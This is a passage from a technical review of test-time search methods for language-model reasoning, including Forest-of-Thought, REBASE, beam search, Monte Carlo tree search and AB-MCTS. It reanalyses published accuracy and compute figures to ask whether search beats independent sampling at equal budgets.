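Later results at small widths also show gains. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) varies the maximum beam width on BBEH-BoardgameQA, a benchmark of logic questions. The error rate falls from 66% at width 1 to 54% at width 3, which the paper uses as its default. It describes a fixed, wide beam as computationally inefficient. *TSLM* (2026) instead varies the number of candidates per node, using a model trained on search trees with up to five. Allowing ten instead of five raised what the paper calls the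 convergence rate from 67.2% to 71.1%. The model could therefore use more breadth than it had seen in training, but doubling the candidates removed only about an eighth of the failures.

### How Forest-of-Thought works

Forest-of-Thought, which Bi and colleagues first posted in December 2024, adds whole trees instead of widening one. Each tree is a Tree of Thoughts search for the Game of 24 and a run of MCTSr for the mathematics benchmarks. MCTSr is a version of Monte Carlo tree search in which the model repeatedly criticises and rewrites complete solutions.

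Before a tree starts, the program finds the most similar question in a collection built from public datasets and places it before the problem, a step the article calls input enhancement. The tree then grows layer by layer from its highest-scoring nodes. Stopping it at the first layer without valid output saves the model calls that deeper layers would have used. But the activation rule tests only validity, so a tree that produces well-formed wrong answers at every layer still gets a vote.

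In the next stage, self-correction, the model scores its own result, and a repair follows if the score is below a threshold. The main text describes the score as derived from the model's output probabilities, but a prompt in the appendix instructs the model to give a harsh mark out of 100. If the task has fixed rules, a program applies them. In the Game of 24, for example, it can check that the numbers left after a step follow from the numbers before it. For other tasks, the model is asked to refine its answer. On GSM8K, accuracy was 87.3% at a threshold of 0.3, 90.1% at 0.5 and 88.0% at 0.6. Moving from the worst setting to the best removed about a fifth of the errors without adding a tree.

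The last stage is a vote, and a language model settles serious disagreements. This combination did about as well as voting alone or leaving every decision to the model when two subtrees were activated, and beat both by 2 points when five were activated.

### Error against the number of subtrees

Bi and colleagues plot GSM8K error against the number of activated subtrees for the base models Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and GLM-4-9B. Error falls for all three as subtrees are added, with diminishing gains, and they call this pattern a scaling law. On MATH, which has five difficulty levels, a forest of four trees improved on MCTSr by roughly 10% at each of levels 1 to 4.

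Bi and colleagues also compared more trees with longer searches. Two trees of four rollouts each were 3.2 points more accurate on GSM8K than one tree of eight, with the same total number of rollouts. They conclude that variety among the solutions matters more than extending each tree. But the two short trees also beat two trees of eight rollouts each, which used twice as many rollouts in total. Variety between trees doesn't obviously explain that result, because the number of trees was the same. Either the extra rewriting reduced accuracy, or differences of this size are partly noise.

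Their most detailed figures are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics. Converted to error rates, they are:

| Computation | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model pass | 11.5% | 17.4% | 94.0% |
| 2 subtrees | 6.7% | 17.0% | 73.3% |
| 4 subtrees | 5.0% | 14.2% | 66.7% |
| 8 subtrees | 3.1% | 13.8% | 53.3% |

MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH. AIME 2024, from a US competition for strong high-school students, has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. The last three entries in the AIME column correspond to 8, 10 and 14 problems solved.

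The step from one pass to two subtrees changes the whole method: it adds rewriting, retrieval and self-correction as well as a second tree. Only the last three rows isolate breadth. If error follows a power law in the number of subtrees *n*, proportional to $n^{-\beta}$, the exponent between 2 and 8 subtrees is

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(E_2/E_8)}{\ln 4},$$

where $E_n$ is the error rate with *n* subtrees. This gives about 0.55 for GSM8K and 0.15 for MATH-500. At those rates, halving the error would take about 3.5 times as many subtrees on GSM8K and about a hundred times as many on MATH-500. The same calculation gives 0.47 for the original Tree of Thoughts between widths 1 and 5, and 0.18 for BoardgameQA between widths 1 and 3, though a place in a beam and a whole tree are different units.

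Three points are very weak evidence for a power law. On GSM8K the exponent rises from 0.42 for the first doubling to 0.69 for the second, so the curve gets steeper. On MATH-500 it drops from 0.26 to 0.04, which looks more like a curve approaching a floor, as should eventually happen with voting. Sampling error could explain either change. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the number of wrong answers falls from 88 with 2 subtrees to 41 with 8. If the two runs are treated as independent, a rough 95% range for the exponent is 0.3 to 0.8. On MATH-500 the wrong answers fall from about 85 to 69, and the range is from just below zero to about 0.4, so these data can't rule out that going from 2 subtrees to 8 made no difference.

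With a stronger base model, there was less error to remove. For QwQ-32B-preview, four subtrees reduced GSM8K error from 4.7% to 2.7% and MATH-500 error from 9.4% to 8.8%, a difference of three problems. On AIME, the forest solved 16 problems and the single pass solved 15.

The starting error rate for the smaller model also looks too high. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives the model a single-pass error rate of 4.8% on GSM8K, compared with Bi and colleagues' 11.5%. Measured from the report's figure, the gain from eight subtrees shrinks from 8.4 points to 1.7, and the forests of two and four trees do slightly worse than one pass. Differences in prompts or in how a program extracts the final answer could explain the discrepancy, but if so, they could also explain part of the apparent gain. In the report's tests, a majority vote over eight ordinary samples had an error rate of 3.3%,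 close to the forest's 3.1%, and choosing among the eight with a trained scorer lowered it to 2.1%.

The forest's AIME result holds up better. With eight subtrees, it solved 14 of the 30 problems, compared with 5 for the developers' single pass and 10 when their scorer picked from 256 samples.

### How much of the gain is breadth?

An ablation, which adds or removes one component at a time, is a more direct test. Bi and colleagues ran one on the Game of 24 with Llama3-8B-Instruct, using two trees throughout.

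| Configuration | Error rate | Model calls per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Two Trees of Thoughts, outputs combined | 89.4% | 32.32 |
| With self-correction | 39.8% | 32.32 |
| With self-correction and input enhancement | 22.0% | 32.32 |
| With both, plus early stopping of invalid trees | 22.0% | 26.99 |

Self-correction raised accuracy from 10.58% to 60.24%, and the retrieved examples raised it to 77.98%. Neither changed the number of trees or model calls. The unchanged call count makes sense if the arithmetic rule made the corrections, because ordinary code can apply it. Such a rule would greatly help a small model that often miscopies the leftover numbers, but the gain would have little to do with search.

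Much of Forest-of-Thought's advantage over plain Tree of Thoughts therefore comes from these additions. The curves of error against number of subtrees still reflect the effect of breadth, since they vary the number of trees within the full method. But the ablation has no row for a large forest without self-correction, so it doesn't show how much breadth alone would reduce error. *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025) offers partial evidence from a separate implementation of Forest-of-Thought, which it used as a baseline. This implementation dropped early stopping and retrieved examples but kept voting and expert judgement, and the paper states that it reproduced the original scaling curves. This suggests that the fall in error as trees are added doesn't depend on retrieval.

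The number of subtrees is also a poor guide to computation. Eight activated subtrees averaged 25.64 model calls in the main Game of 24 result, while two averaged 26.99 in the ablation. This is probably because the program stops as soon as it finds a working solution, which can happen before all the subtrees have run. Call counts are hard to compare across methods too. The same results table lists 13.74 calls for Tree of Thoughts at width 5, but the released code makes 16 generation calls at that width before any scoring.

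*Guideline Forest* (2025) measured token use on the number theory problems in MATH-500, where no simple check can end the search early. Forest-of-Thought used 21.8 thousand tokens per problem, about three times the 7.2 thousand used by Tree of Thoughts, which searches a single tree.

That check also changes what the puzzle results measure. Bi and colleagues say the search stops once a branch matches the ground truth. Checking a Game of 24 solution only requires arithmetic, but stopping at a correct one removes the problem of choosing between answers, so the remaining error comes almost entirely from failing to find a solution. Their forest of eight subtrees solved 96.84% of the 95 puzzles, leaving three unsolved. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 93.7% for a forest of four on the same set, which leaves six. Doubling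 the forest appears to halve the error, but this is based on a difference of only three puzzles.

The 74% that Bi and colleagues list for Tree of Thoughts is the original GPT-4 result on 100 puzzles, not a measurement on this set. A good stopping rule can also matter as much as width. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% success on the game with a search that prioritizes depth and can stop when it reaches the target. A breadth-first search has to finish every layer before it reaches any complete equation. The 81% result used 15.3 thousand tokens and counted a puzzle as solved if either of two runs succeeded.

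### When branches repeat each other

One reason for diminishing returns is that new branches often resemble old ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) examined this in a beam search on GSM8K, with Llama 3.1 8B, a beam width of 20 and 20 candidates per node. At each intermediate state, it compared the similarity of the continuations with the number of distinct final answers they produced. The average rank correlation was close to −0.5, meaning that more similar continuations tended to produce fewer distinct answers. Steps with varied candidates led to higher accuracy, while steps with near-identical candidates gained almost nothing from the same budget.

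Cause and effect are hard to separate. A model may write twenty similar continuations because the step is easy and they are already correct, in which case more variety would not help. The finding is still useful for deciding where to branch, since extra candidates are wasted on a step where they are all similar, whatever the reason.

Merging similar branches shows roughly how much of a tree is redundant. *Chopping Trees* (2025) groups partial solutions with similar meanings during the search and continues only one from each group. On benchmarks including GSM8K and MATH-500, this explored 85–90% fewer nodes on average at comparable accuracy, but the search ran at most 2.3 times faster. *GraphPO* (2026), which samples reasoning trees to train models, found that trees beat separate chains at small budgets because branches share their early steps. The advantage shrank at larger budgets, apparently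 because later branches reached similar states by different routes and the search expanded each state separately.

Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, measured the clustering directly and tried to reduce it. Qwen3-30B wrote eight responses to each of 100 creative-writing prompts from NoveltyBench, which tests whether a model can give meaningfully different responses to the same request. A trained classifier then grouped the responses that were functionally the same. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, eight Tree of Thoughts branches contained an average of only 2.0 distinct responses, and eight independent chains contained 2.3. At a temperature of 1.0, which makes the model's word choices more random, the averages were 2.8 and 3.0. The trees were only one step deep, so shared early steps cannot explain the repetition.

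The alternative gives each branch a different instruction. A controller chooses an action from a list, here a combination of a personality trait and an audience age, and the program writes matching opening words that the model has to continue. This produced 4.2 to 4.9 distinct responses out of eight, compared with 5.6 for human writers, and a language model also rated the responses higher in quality. Listing the actions in the Tree of Thoughts prompt without enforcing them produced only 2.4 to 3.3, so most of the gain came from assigning the branches different openings.

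Creative writing has no error rate, and in mathematics the value of varied branches depends on how the program chooses an answer. If it can check answers reliably, one unusual branch that reaches the right answer can be enough. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection* added branches that work backwards from 24 to the forward ones and solved all 95 puzzles, where a forest of four had missed the equivalent of six. A single right answer can lose a majority vote, which may be why varied prompts barely improved voting in Yu and colleagues' tests.

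## Does tree search beat independent sampling at equal compute?

The measurements so far mostly compare a wide search with a narrower one or with a single chain. A single chain uses only a small part of the compute that a search uses, so anyone with a fixed budget also needs to know how well independent sampling would do with it. In *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B solved 39.6% of problems with a single chain, 54.3% with best-of-N, which samples whole solutions and picks one, and 56.9% with beam search, averaged over three mathematics tests and one programming test. Sampling whole solutions therefore accounts for 14.6 points of beam search's 17.3-point gain over a single chain, and searching step by step adds 2.7.

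The baseline should also use the same scorer as the search; otherwise, the measured benefit of tree search includes the benefit of having a scorer. An equal budget should mean equal tokens, arithmetic operations or money, including what the scorer uses. Few of the comparisons below meet all these conditions.

### How REBASE shares out its budget

Wu and colleagues designed REBASE, short for "reward balanced search", to return as many finished solutions as ordinary sampling while growing more of them from promising beginnings. Given a target of *N* solutions, it works as follows:

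1. The model samples *N* first steps. The budget *B* starts at *N*.
2. A PRM scores every new partial solution. Finished solutions leave the tree, and *B* falls by their number.
3. The program divides what remains of *B* among the unfinished partial solutions. Partial solution *j*, with score $R_j$, receives

$$W_j = \mathrm{Round}\left(B\,\frac{e^{R_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T}}\right)$$

continuations, where *T* is a temperature that controls how strongly the program favours high scores.

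4. The model writes those continuations, each one step long, and the program returns to the second step until *B* reaches zero.

Suppose four partial solutions have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the budget is 16 continuations. At *T* = 0.1, the value Wu and colleagues used, the solutions receive 11, 4, 1 and 0 continuations, respectively. A beam search that kept the best two would give 8 each to those two and none to the others. At *T* = 1, the split would be nearly even, with five for the best and three for the worst.

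Wu and colleagues tested REBASE on MATH-500 with Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llemma, a mathematics model. They used a 34-billion-parameter Llemma model as the PRM and chose final answers by weighted voting for both sampling and REBASE.

| Generator | Sampling: accuracy (solutions) | Operations | REBASE: accuracy (solutions) | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% (256) | 8.70 × 10¹⁴ | 45.0% (32) | 1.36 × 10¹⁴ |
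| Llemma-7B | 45.5% (256) | 10.0 × 10¹⁴ | 46.8% (32) | 1.48 × 10¹⁴ |
| Llemma-34B | 46.7% (64) | 12.1 × 10¹⁴ | 49.2% (32) | 7.08 × 10¹⁴ |

With Mistral-7B, REBASE had an error rate of 55.0%, compared with 57.2% for sampling, and used less than a sixth of the listed operations. That difference is 11 problems out of 500, which wouldn't mean much alone, but REBASE did better with all three generators. The gap is wider when both methods produce the same number of solutions. With 32 solutions each, Mistral-7B had an error rate of 60.3% with sampling and 55.0% with REBASE, which used about 25% more operations.

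Most of this gain comes from a better pool of solutions rather than better selection of the final answer. With a plain majority vote, the same pools gave 36.1% for sampling and 44.1% for REBASE. Weighting the votes added 3.6 points for sampling but only 0.9 for REBASE. Wu and colleagues suggest that weighting helped REBASE less because its solutions already had uniformly high ratings.

REBASE's advantage depended on problem difficulty. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B with 32 solutions scored 89.1% using sampling and 89.8% using REBASE. Within MATH, the two methods did about equally well on levels 1 and 2, and REBASE did better on levels 3 to 5. On MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, REBASE with 8 solutions matched sampling with 16, and REBASE with 16 matched sampling with 32.

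Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search did worse than sampling at every budget in the MATH-500 comparison. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the tokens it uses to estimate node values. Many of the paths it explores never become finished solutions, so there are fewer answers to count in the final vote.

### Did the operation counts include the scorer?

For 32 samples from Mistral-7B, Wu and colleagues list the same compute, 1.092 × 10¹⁴ operations, for majority vote and best-of-N. Only best-of-N runs the 34-billion-parameter scorer, so the figure must cover generating the samples but not scoring them.

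The omitted scoring compute is large, because reading a token with the 34B scorer takes roughly five times as much arithmetic as writing one with the 7B model. If the scorer reads each token once, REBASE with 32 solutions takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, not 1.36 × 10¹⁴. An implementation that rereads the whole partial solution after every step would need more. Including the scorer doesn't alter the comparison with weighted voting, which also uses it and needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations for its 256 solutions once scoring is counted.

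Counting the scorer's compute does change the comparison with plain majority voting, which needs no scorer. A plain vote over 256 samples uses 8.7 × 10¹⁴ operations, about the same as REBASE with 32 solutions. REBASE is probably still more accurate, since Wu and colleagues found that weighted voting consistently beat plain voting, so the plain vote's accuracy should be below the weighted vote's 42.8%. But the sixfold saving in compute disappears, leaving only a modest gain in accuracy.

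*Every Rollout Counts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted the PRM's compute. It paired Llama-3.2-1B with a 7B PRM, which performed 87% of all operations in the REBASE run. *LATTS* (2025) used 1B and 3B generators, mainly with a 7B PRM, but left the PRM out of its compute curves "for simplicity". With a generator this small, generating tokens is a minor part of the total compute.

With the compute that Wang and colleagues used for 256 REBASE solutions, the 1B model could have generated about 2,000 chains for a plain majority vote. REBASE reached 67.4% on MATH-500, while Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) list 39.0% for majority voting with the same model in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*. The accuracy of majority voting levels off as votes are added, so even 2,000 votes are very unlikely to close the 28-point gap. This comparison doesn't show whether a larger generator would have been a better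 use of the compute.

### Beam search and lookahead

The other early comparison, also from August 2024, is less favourable to search. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on the same 500 problems. They first trained a PRM on human ratings of GPT-4's solutions, but found that even best-of-N could exploit its mistakes. They then trained one on PaLM 2's own solutions to predict the share of attempts from each step that would succeed.

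Snell and colleagues tested budgets from 4 to 256 generations, where one generation is one complete answer. With a budget of *N*, their beam search samples *N* first steps, keeps the *N*/*M* with the highest scores, and samples *M* continuations of each, which restores the total to *N*. It repeats this for up to 40 rounds, then takes a weighted vote over the finished answers. They call *M* the beam width, but here the term means *N*/*M*, the number of partial solutions kept per round. At *N* = 64 and *M* = 4, the search keeps 16. They tried *M* = 4 and *M* = √*N*.

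In lookahead search, the model writes up to *k* further steps before a step is scored, choosing the most probable token each time. The PRM's score at the end of that preview becomes the score of the original step. This should make the ratings more accurate, since steps near the end of a solution are easier for a PRM to score. The previews require extra generation, so Snell and colleagues count *N* candidates per round as *N*(*k* + 1) generations. With *k* = 3, a budget of 256 generations allows only 64 candidates per round. They regard lookahead as representative of how Monte Carlo tree search would work with a trained scorer.

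Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse than best-of-N. Lookahead generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget.

To see where the gains and losses came from, Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by the model's pass@1, which they estimated from 2,048 samples per problem. They compared best-of-N with beam search at *M* = 4:

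| Difficulty group | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (easiest) | Beam search got worse as its budget grew; best-of-N did not |
| 3 and 4 | Beam search consistently beat best-of-N |
| 5 (hardest) | Neither method made much progress |

At high budgets these effects roughly cancelled, and the two methods had similar accuracy over the whole test set. Snell and colleagues suggest that on easy problems the scorer is mostly right, so selecting more strongly on its scores mainly amplifies its errors. Some searches ended in repetitive filler, and others in solutions only one or two steps long. On harder problems, the model seldom reaches a right answer unaided, and guidance at each step can steer it towards one.

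Picking the best method for each difficulty group nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the budget, for instance 16 generations instead of 64. That figure leaves out the compute used to measure each problem's difficulty. The measurement took 2,048 samples, eight times the largest search budget in the study, so the saving is an estimate of what might be possible if measuring difficulty took little compute.

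### Why the two studies disagree

They disagree less than their headline results suggest. Wu and colleagues didn't test this kind of beam search, and Snell and colleagues didn't test REBASE. Both found that search helped mainly on harder problems, and both found that methods which spend tokens on looking ahead lost to sampling. The final vote can't explain much either, since both studies relied mainly on votes weighted by the scorer. (It can matter elsewhere. With one PRM, Liu and colleagues saw accuracy range from 83.0% to 87.0% depending on how the program combined the finished answers, while with another it moved by less than half a point.)

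The search rule is the best-supported explanation. Wang and colleagues ran REBASE and beam search with the same generator, PRM and weighted vote. They also ran diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), which splits the beam into independent subtrees and keeps the best candidate in each. With 256 solutions on MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B reached 67.4% with REBASE, 63.6% with beam search and 62.0% with DVTS. Total operations, including scoring, differed by less than 10%. Wang and colleagues left independent sampling out of this table because its accuracy was much lower.

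Beam search could lag for theoretical reasons. Wang and colleagues model the PRM's score as a noisy estimate of the chance that a partial solution will succeed, and look for the division of the budget that makes at least one success most likely. The whole budget should go to the top candidate if the scores are fully reliable, and should be spread more widely the less reliable they are. REBASE falls between these extremes. Rohatgi and colleagues show that hard cut-offs can fail even when the scores contain no errors. In their example, the beam drops every continuation of the better first step by the halfway point, unless its width grows exponentially with the length of the solution. A method that samples answers in proportion to their reward avoids this.

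REBASE has a weakness: it counts similar partial solutions separately. If five of six partial solutions follow the same idea and all six have equal scores, that idea gets five-sixths of the budget. Wang and colleagues' method, DORA, uses a text-similarity model to give near-duplicates smaller shares. With 64 solutions, DORA reached 68.7% accuracy using less than a third of the operations that REBASE needed for 67.4%, even counting those used by the similarity model.

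The scorers also differed. Wu and colleagues' PRM was about five times the size of their 7B generators, and a larger scorer may be harder to exploit, though neither study tested this. According to Liu and colleagues, the PRM was trained on data from a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on MetaMath, a set of worked mathematics solutions. Wu and colleagues had fine-tuned their Llemma generators on MetaMath too, so the PRM was probably rating solutions in a familiar style. That familiarity can't fully explain REBASE's gains, because REBASE also raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B-Instruct from 39.5% to 43.7% at 32 solutions.

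The studies also measured compute differently. Snell and colleagues counted finished answers, so a two-step solution counted as much as a twenty-step one. Their beam search sometimes produced very short solutions, so it may have used fewer tokens than its nominal budget implied. Liu and colleagues found that such differences can be large. With the same generator and budget, their beam search used nearly twice as many tokens with one PRM as with another.

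### What held up with newer models

In the broadest replication, Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generators of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with seven PRMs, at budgets of 4 to 256, and found that no method was best overall. Search did better than best-of-N with the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math PRMs. With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, best-of-N usually did better, and searches with Llama-3.1-8B did worse than even majority voting. Liu and colleagues attribute this to PRMs rating solutions unlike those they were trained on. Search relies on these ratings at every step, while best-of-N uses them only once, at the end.

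Search beat best-of-N for small Qwen2.5 models and lost to it for large ones. With generators under 7 billion parameters, best-of-N was better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones, the same pattern Snell and colleagues found. With models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, DVTS did well on easy and medium problems and beam search was better on hard ones. At 72 billion, best-of-N was best at every difficulty. A problem counted as easy if the generator solved it in more than half of its attempts and hard if it solved it in fewer than a tenth, so the hard group included problems the generator had some chance of solving.

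Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a strong generator for its size, with the PRM made for it. Over 23 sets of problems, the best version of beam search did no better than best-of-8, despite generating 2.6 times as many tokens. Beam search averaged 71.9% and best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. More breadth also didn't help a search that kept only one partial solution. Raising its candidates per step from 6 to 20 more than tripled the tokens, and accuracy went from 71.6% to 71.2%.

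Monte Carlo tree search averaged 71.2% in the same tests and generated 11 times as many tokens as best-of-8. Its average was lower than best-of-8's only because of one dataset, MMLU-STEM, where it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that dataset, tree search averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 averaged 72.6%, a gain of 0.4 points for 11 times the tokens.

Xu and colleagues found that beam search beat independent sampling with generators that had more room to improve. Each row in the table below averages accuracy over a different set of tests, so figures are comparable only within a row.

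| Study | Generator | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search tokens, relative to best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinquin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.7% | 71.9% | 256% |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 56.9% | 69% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 30.7% | 34.4% | 125% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 38.8% | 40.7% | 132% |

The Llama result favors search most clearly, since search reached higher accuracy with fewer tokens. In the Qwen3 tests, where the generator also scored its own outputs, search's larger token budget may explain part of its lead. Neither study's token counts include scoring. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) and *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) also report gains from beam search over sampling baselines in models trained to reason at length.

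Beam search has not reliably beaten best-of-N at small budgets. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) compares PRM-guided beam search with best-of-N at equal numbers of parallel solutions, 16 or 64, on four mathematics tests with two small generators. At 16, beam search was ahead in one of eight comparisons, by a tenth of a point, and behind in six. At 64, it was ahead in four and behind in three. This reverses the pattern in Snell and colleagues' results, although half of the comparisons use the small AIME tests and none uses a budget below 16.

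*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. At matched compute on GSM8K, picking among 8 finished samples gave 75.1% accuracy, while guiding generation with a process reward model (PRM) gave 65.2%. The gap grew to 12.7 points at a budget of 32. The scorer used to pick among finished samples was trained on final outcomes and the PRM was trained on steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search.

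Search methods that share REBASE's central idea, that a search should not simply keep the top-scoring partial solutions, have done better than plain beam search. Joo and Klabjan changed only beam search's selection rule, subtracting a penalty when the kept partial solutions resemble one another. They reasoned that a PRM that overrates one solution will probably overrate its near-copies too. The modified search beat best-of-N in 11 of the 16 comparisons and tied in the other five. On MATH-500 with 64 solutions, Phi-3.5-mini scored 70.2% with the modified search, 66.4% with plain beam search and 65.8% with best-of-N. At a budget of 16, the new rule added 0.27% to the running time.

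Xu and colleagues instead kept available the partial solutions that a beam would discard. Their search extends the most promising node by one step at a time and caps the number of nodes at each depth. Once a layer is full, the search can no longer extend any node above it, which prevents it from spending its whole budget near the root. With Qwen3-14B, this method reached 45.7%, compared with 38.8% for best-of-N, and generated 18% fewer tokens. It can also stop as soon as enough finished solutions agree, which may account for part of the reduction. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 62.4%, 8.1 points above best-of-N, but generated 41% more tokens.

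## What do more rollouts buy in Monte Carlo tree search?

Monte Carlo tree search also keeps every partial solution available, but its budget is a number of rollouts rather than places. A beam search can generate and score all its candidates for a step at once, but rollouts normally run one after another because each uses the visit counts and average values that the previous one updated.

Those averages are imprecise at first. Suppose the search estimates a node's value by playing on to a final answer, which turns out right half the time. After one visit, the estimate is either 0 or 1. Its standard error is 0.125 after 16 independent visits and 0.05 after 100. A search with 64 rollouts and four possible first steps averages 16 visits per step, which is enough to tell a hopeless step from a good one, but not a 50% success rate from a 60% one. A trained scorer gives a less erratic value on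 the first visit, but more visits don't remove a bias that affects its scores throughout a branch.

### One choice between two nodes

The selection formula from the first section, $Q + c\sqrt{\ln N / n}$, is usually called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). It adds an exploration bonus to a child's average value *Q*. The bonus falls with the child's own visits *n* and rises with its parent's visits *N*. Suppose a parent has 20 visits, 15 of them to child A and 5 to child B.

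| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Visits | 15 | 5 |
| Score at *c* = 1.4 | 0.70 + 0.63 = 1.33 | 0.50 + 1.08 = 1.58 |
| Score at *c* = 0.5 | 0.70 + 0.22 = 0.92 | 0.50 + 0.39 = 0.89 |

At *c* = 1.4 the search visits B, although A has done better so far. If B's average stays at 0.50, B gets four visits in a row before the search returns to A. At *c* = 0.5 the search stays with A, which keeps the tree narrower.

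Many language-model systems use a variant called PUCT, which also uses the model's probability of writing each step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the bonus as $c\,P\sqrt{N}/(1+n)$, where *P* is that probability. Wei and colleagues list values of *c* between 1 and 4 for mathematics. If the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, the scores at *c* = 1.4 become 1.05 and 0.60, and the search stays with A. This saves rollouts when the model gives good steps a high probability, but makes the search slow to try a correct step that the model rates as unlikely.

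Neither formula determines how many children a node should have. Under UCT, an unvisited child has an infinite bonus, so the search tries every child once before returning to any. This works in a board game, where each position has a finite number of legal moves. But a language model can always generate another candidate, so a search that followed the rule literally would never get past the first step. Most systems avoid this by fixing the number of children per node, which caps breadth regardless of the number of rollouts.

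### Letting the search choose its own width

Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Wider or Deeper?*, removed that ceiling with Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search (AB-MCTS). Every node is a complete solution, and each rollout adds one with a single model call. The call either writes a fresh solution or revises an existing one using feedback, such as error messages from failed tests. AB-MCTS would amount to repeated sampling if it always wrote fresh solutions, and would give a single chain of drafts if it always revised the latest one.

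To choose, the search gives every node an extra child that stands for "write a new one here" and then uses Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution for the score each option would produce, draws one random number from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. In one variant the distribution is a Beta distribution whose two parameters start at 0.5. Each observed score *r*, between 0 and 1, adds *r* to the first parameter and 1 − *r* to the second. For example, an option that has produced scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 has parameters of 2.6 and 1.4, with a mean of 0.65. An option with no scores has a mean of 0.5 but a much wider spread, and its draw is higher about 39% of the time. As scores accumulate, the distributions narrow and the search tries the weaker option less often.

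Another variant, AB-MCTS-M, estimates how much solutions to the current problem vary in quality and uses that to predict how good a new one might be. If the existing solutions vary a lot, a new one is more likely to be excellent, so the search is more likely to widen.

Misaki and colleagues compared three variants with repeated sampling and with a standard tree search that adds five children per expansion. Each method had 128 model calls per problem. LiveCodeBench and CodeContest contain competitive programming problems. The search could run a few public tests on these problems, and hidden tests were used to score the final answers. ARC-AGI contains puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples of transformed grids. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

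| Test and model | Repeated sampling | Standard MCTS | AB-MCTS (three variants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 37.8 | 36.7 | 38.7–39.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-V3 | 40.7 | 43.2 | 42.3–43.0 |
| CodeContest, GPT-4o | 37.9 | 37.5 | 40.2–40.6 |
| CodeContest, DeepSeek-V3 | 43.2 | 43.8 | 43.4–44.8 |
| ARC-AGI, GPT-4o | 15.0 | 9.0 | 12.3–14.0 |
| ARC-AGI, DeepSeek-V3 | 18.6 | 14.0 | 16.0–18.3 |

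AB-MCTS beat repeated sampling in all four programming comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.7 points. With GPT-4o, its lead appeared at about 8 calls on LiveCodeBench and 32 on CodeContest. On ARC-AGI, repeated sampling was still ahead of every variant at 128 calls. When Misaki and colleagues extended the DeepSeek-V3 run to 512 calls, repeated sampling began to level off after about 200, while AB-MCTS kept improving and overtook it. Standard tree search also kept improving but stayed well below AB-MCTS.

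A similar crossover appears in Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI*, which covers 120 tasks from the harder ARC-AGI-2 set. With up to 250 calls to o4-mini, repeated sampling found a right solution for 23% of tasks and AB-MCTS for 27.5%, a difference of about five tasks. The gap became clearer after about 50 calls. These are pass@250 figures, which don't measure whether a system can choose the right answer from its attempts. A version that also used two other models found right solutions for over 30% of tasks but solved only 19.2% when a simple rule picked two answers to submit, a loss of more than ten points.

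Equal numbers of calls don't mean equal compute, either. A revision call must process the earlier solution and its feedback, whereas repeated samples all start from the same short prompt and can run in parallel. Leads of one or two points on the programming tests might disappear if these differences were counted.

### The comparison in tokens

Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, ran a stricter comparison. They gave every method 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 output tokens per problem, and used the same 7-billion-parameter PRM to score steps and pick the final answer. Repeated sampling is therefore best-of-N here. They also tested LiteSearch, which stops as soon as a finished answer scores above 0.9, and a method of their own, Budget-Guided MCTS. These are the accuracies on the hardest of MATH-500's five levels,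 averaged over three runs:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, 10K | 20K | 30K | Qwen3-32B, 10K | 20K | 30K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 39.3% | 43.8% | 45.0% | 76.6% | 76.1% | 76.6% |
| Standard MCTS | 33.3% | 40.6% | 43.0% | 70.4% | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| AB-MCTS-M | 31.1% | 32.3% | 34.3% | 74.9% | 77.1% | 76.6% |
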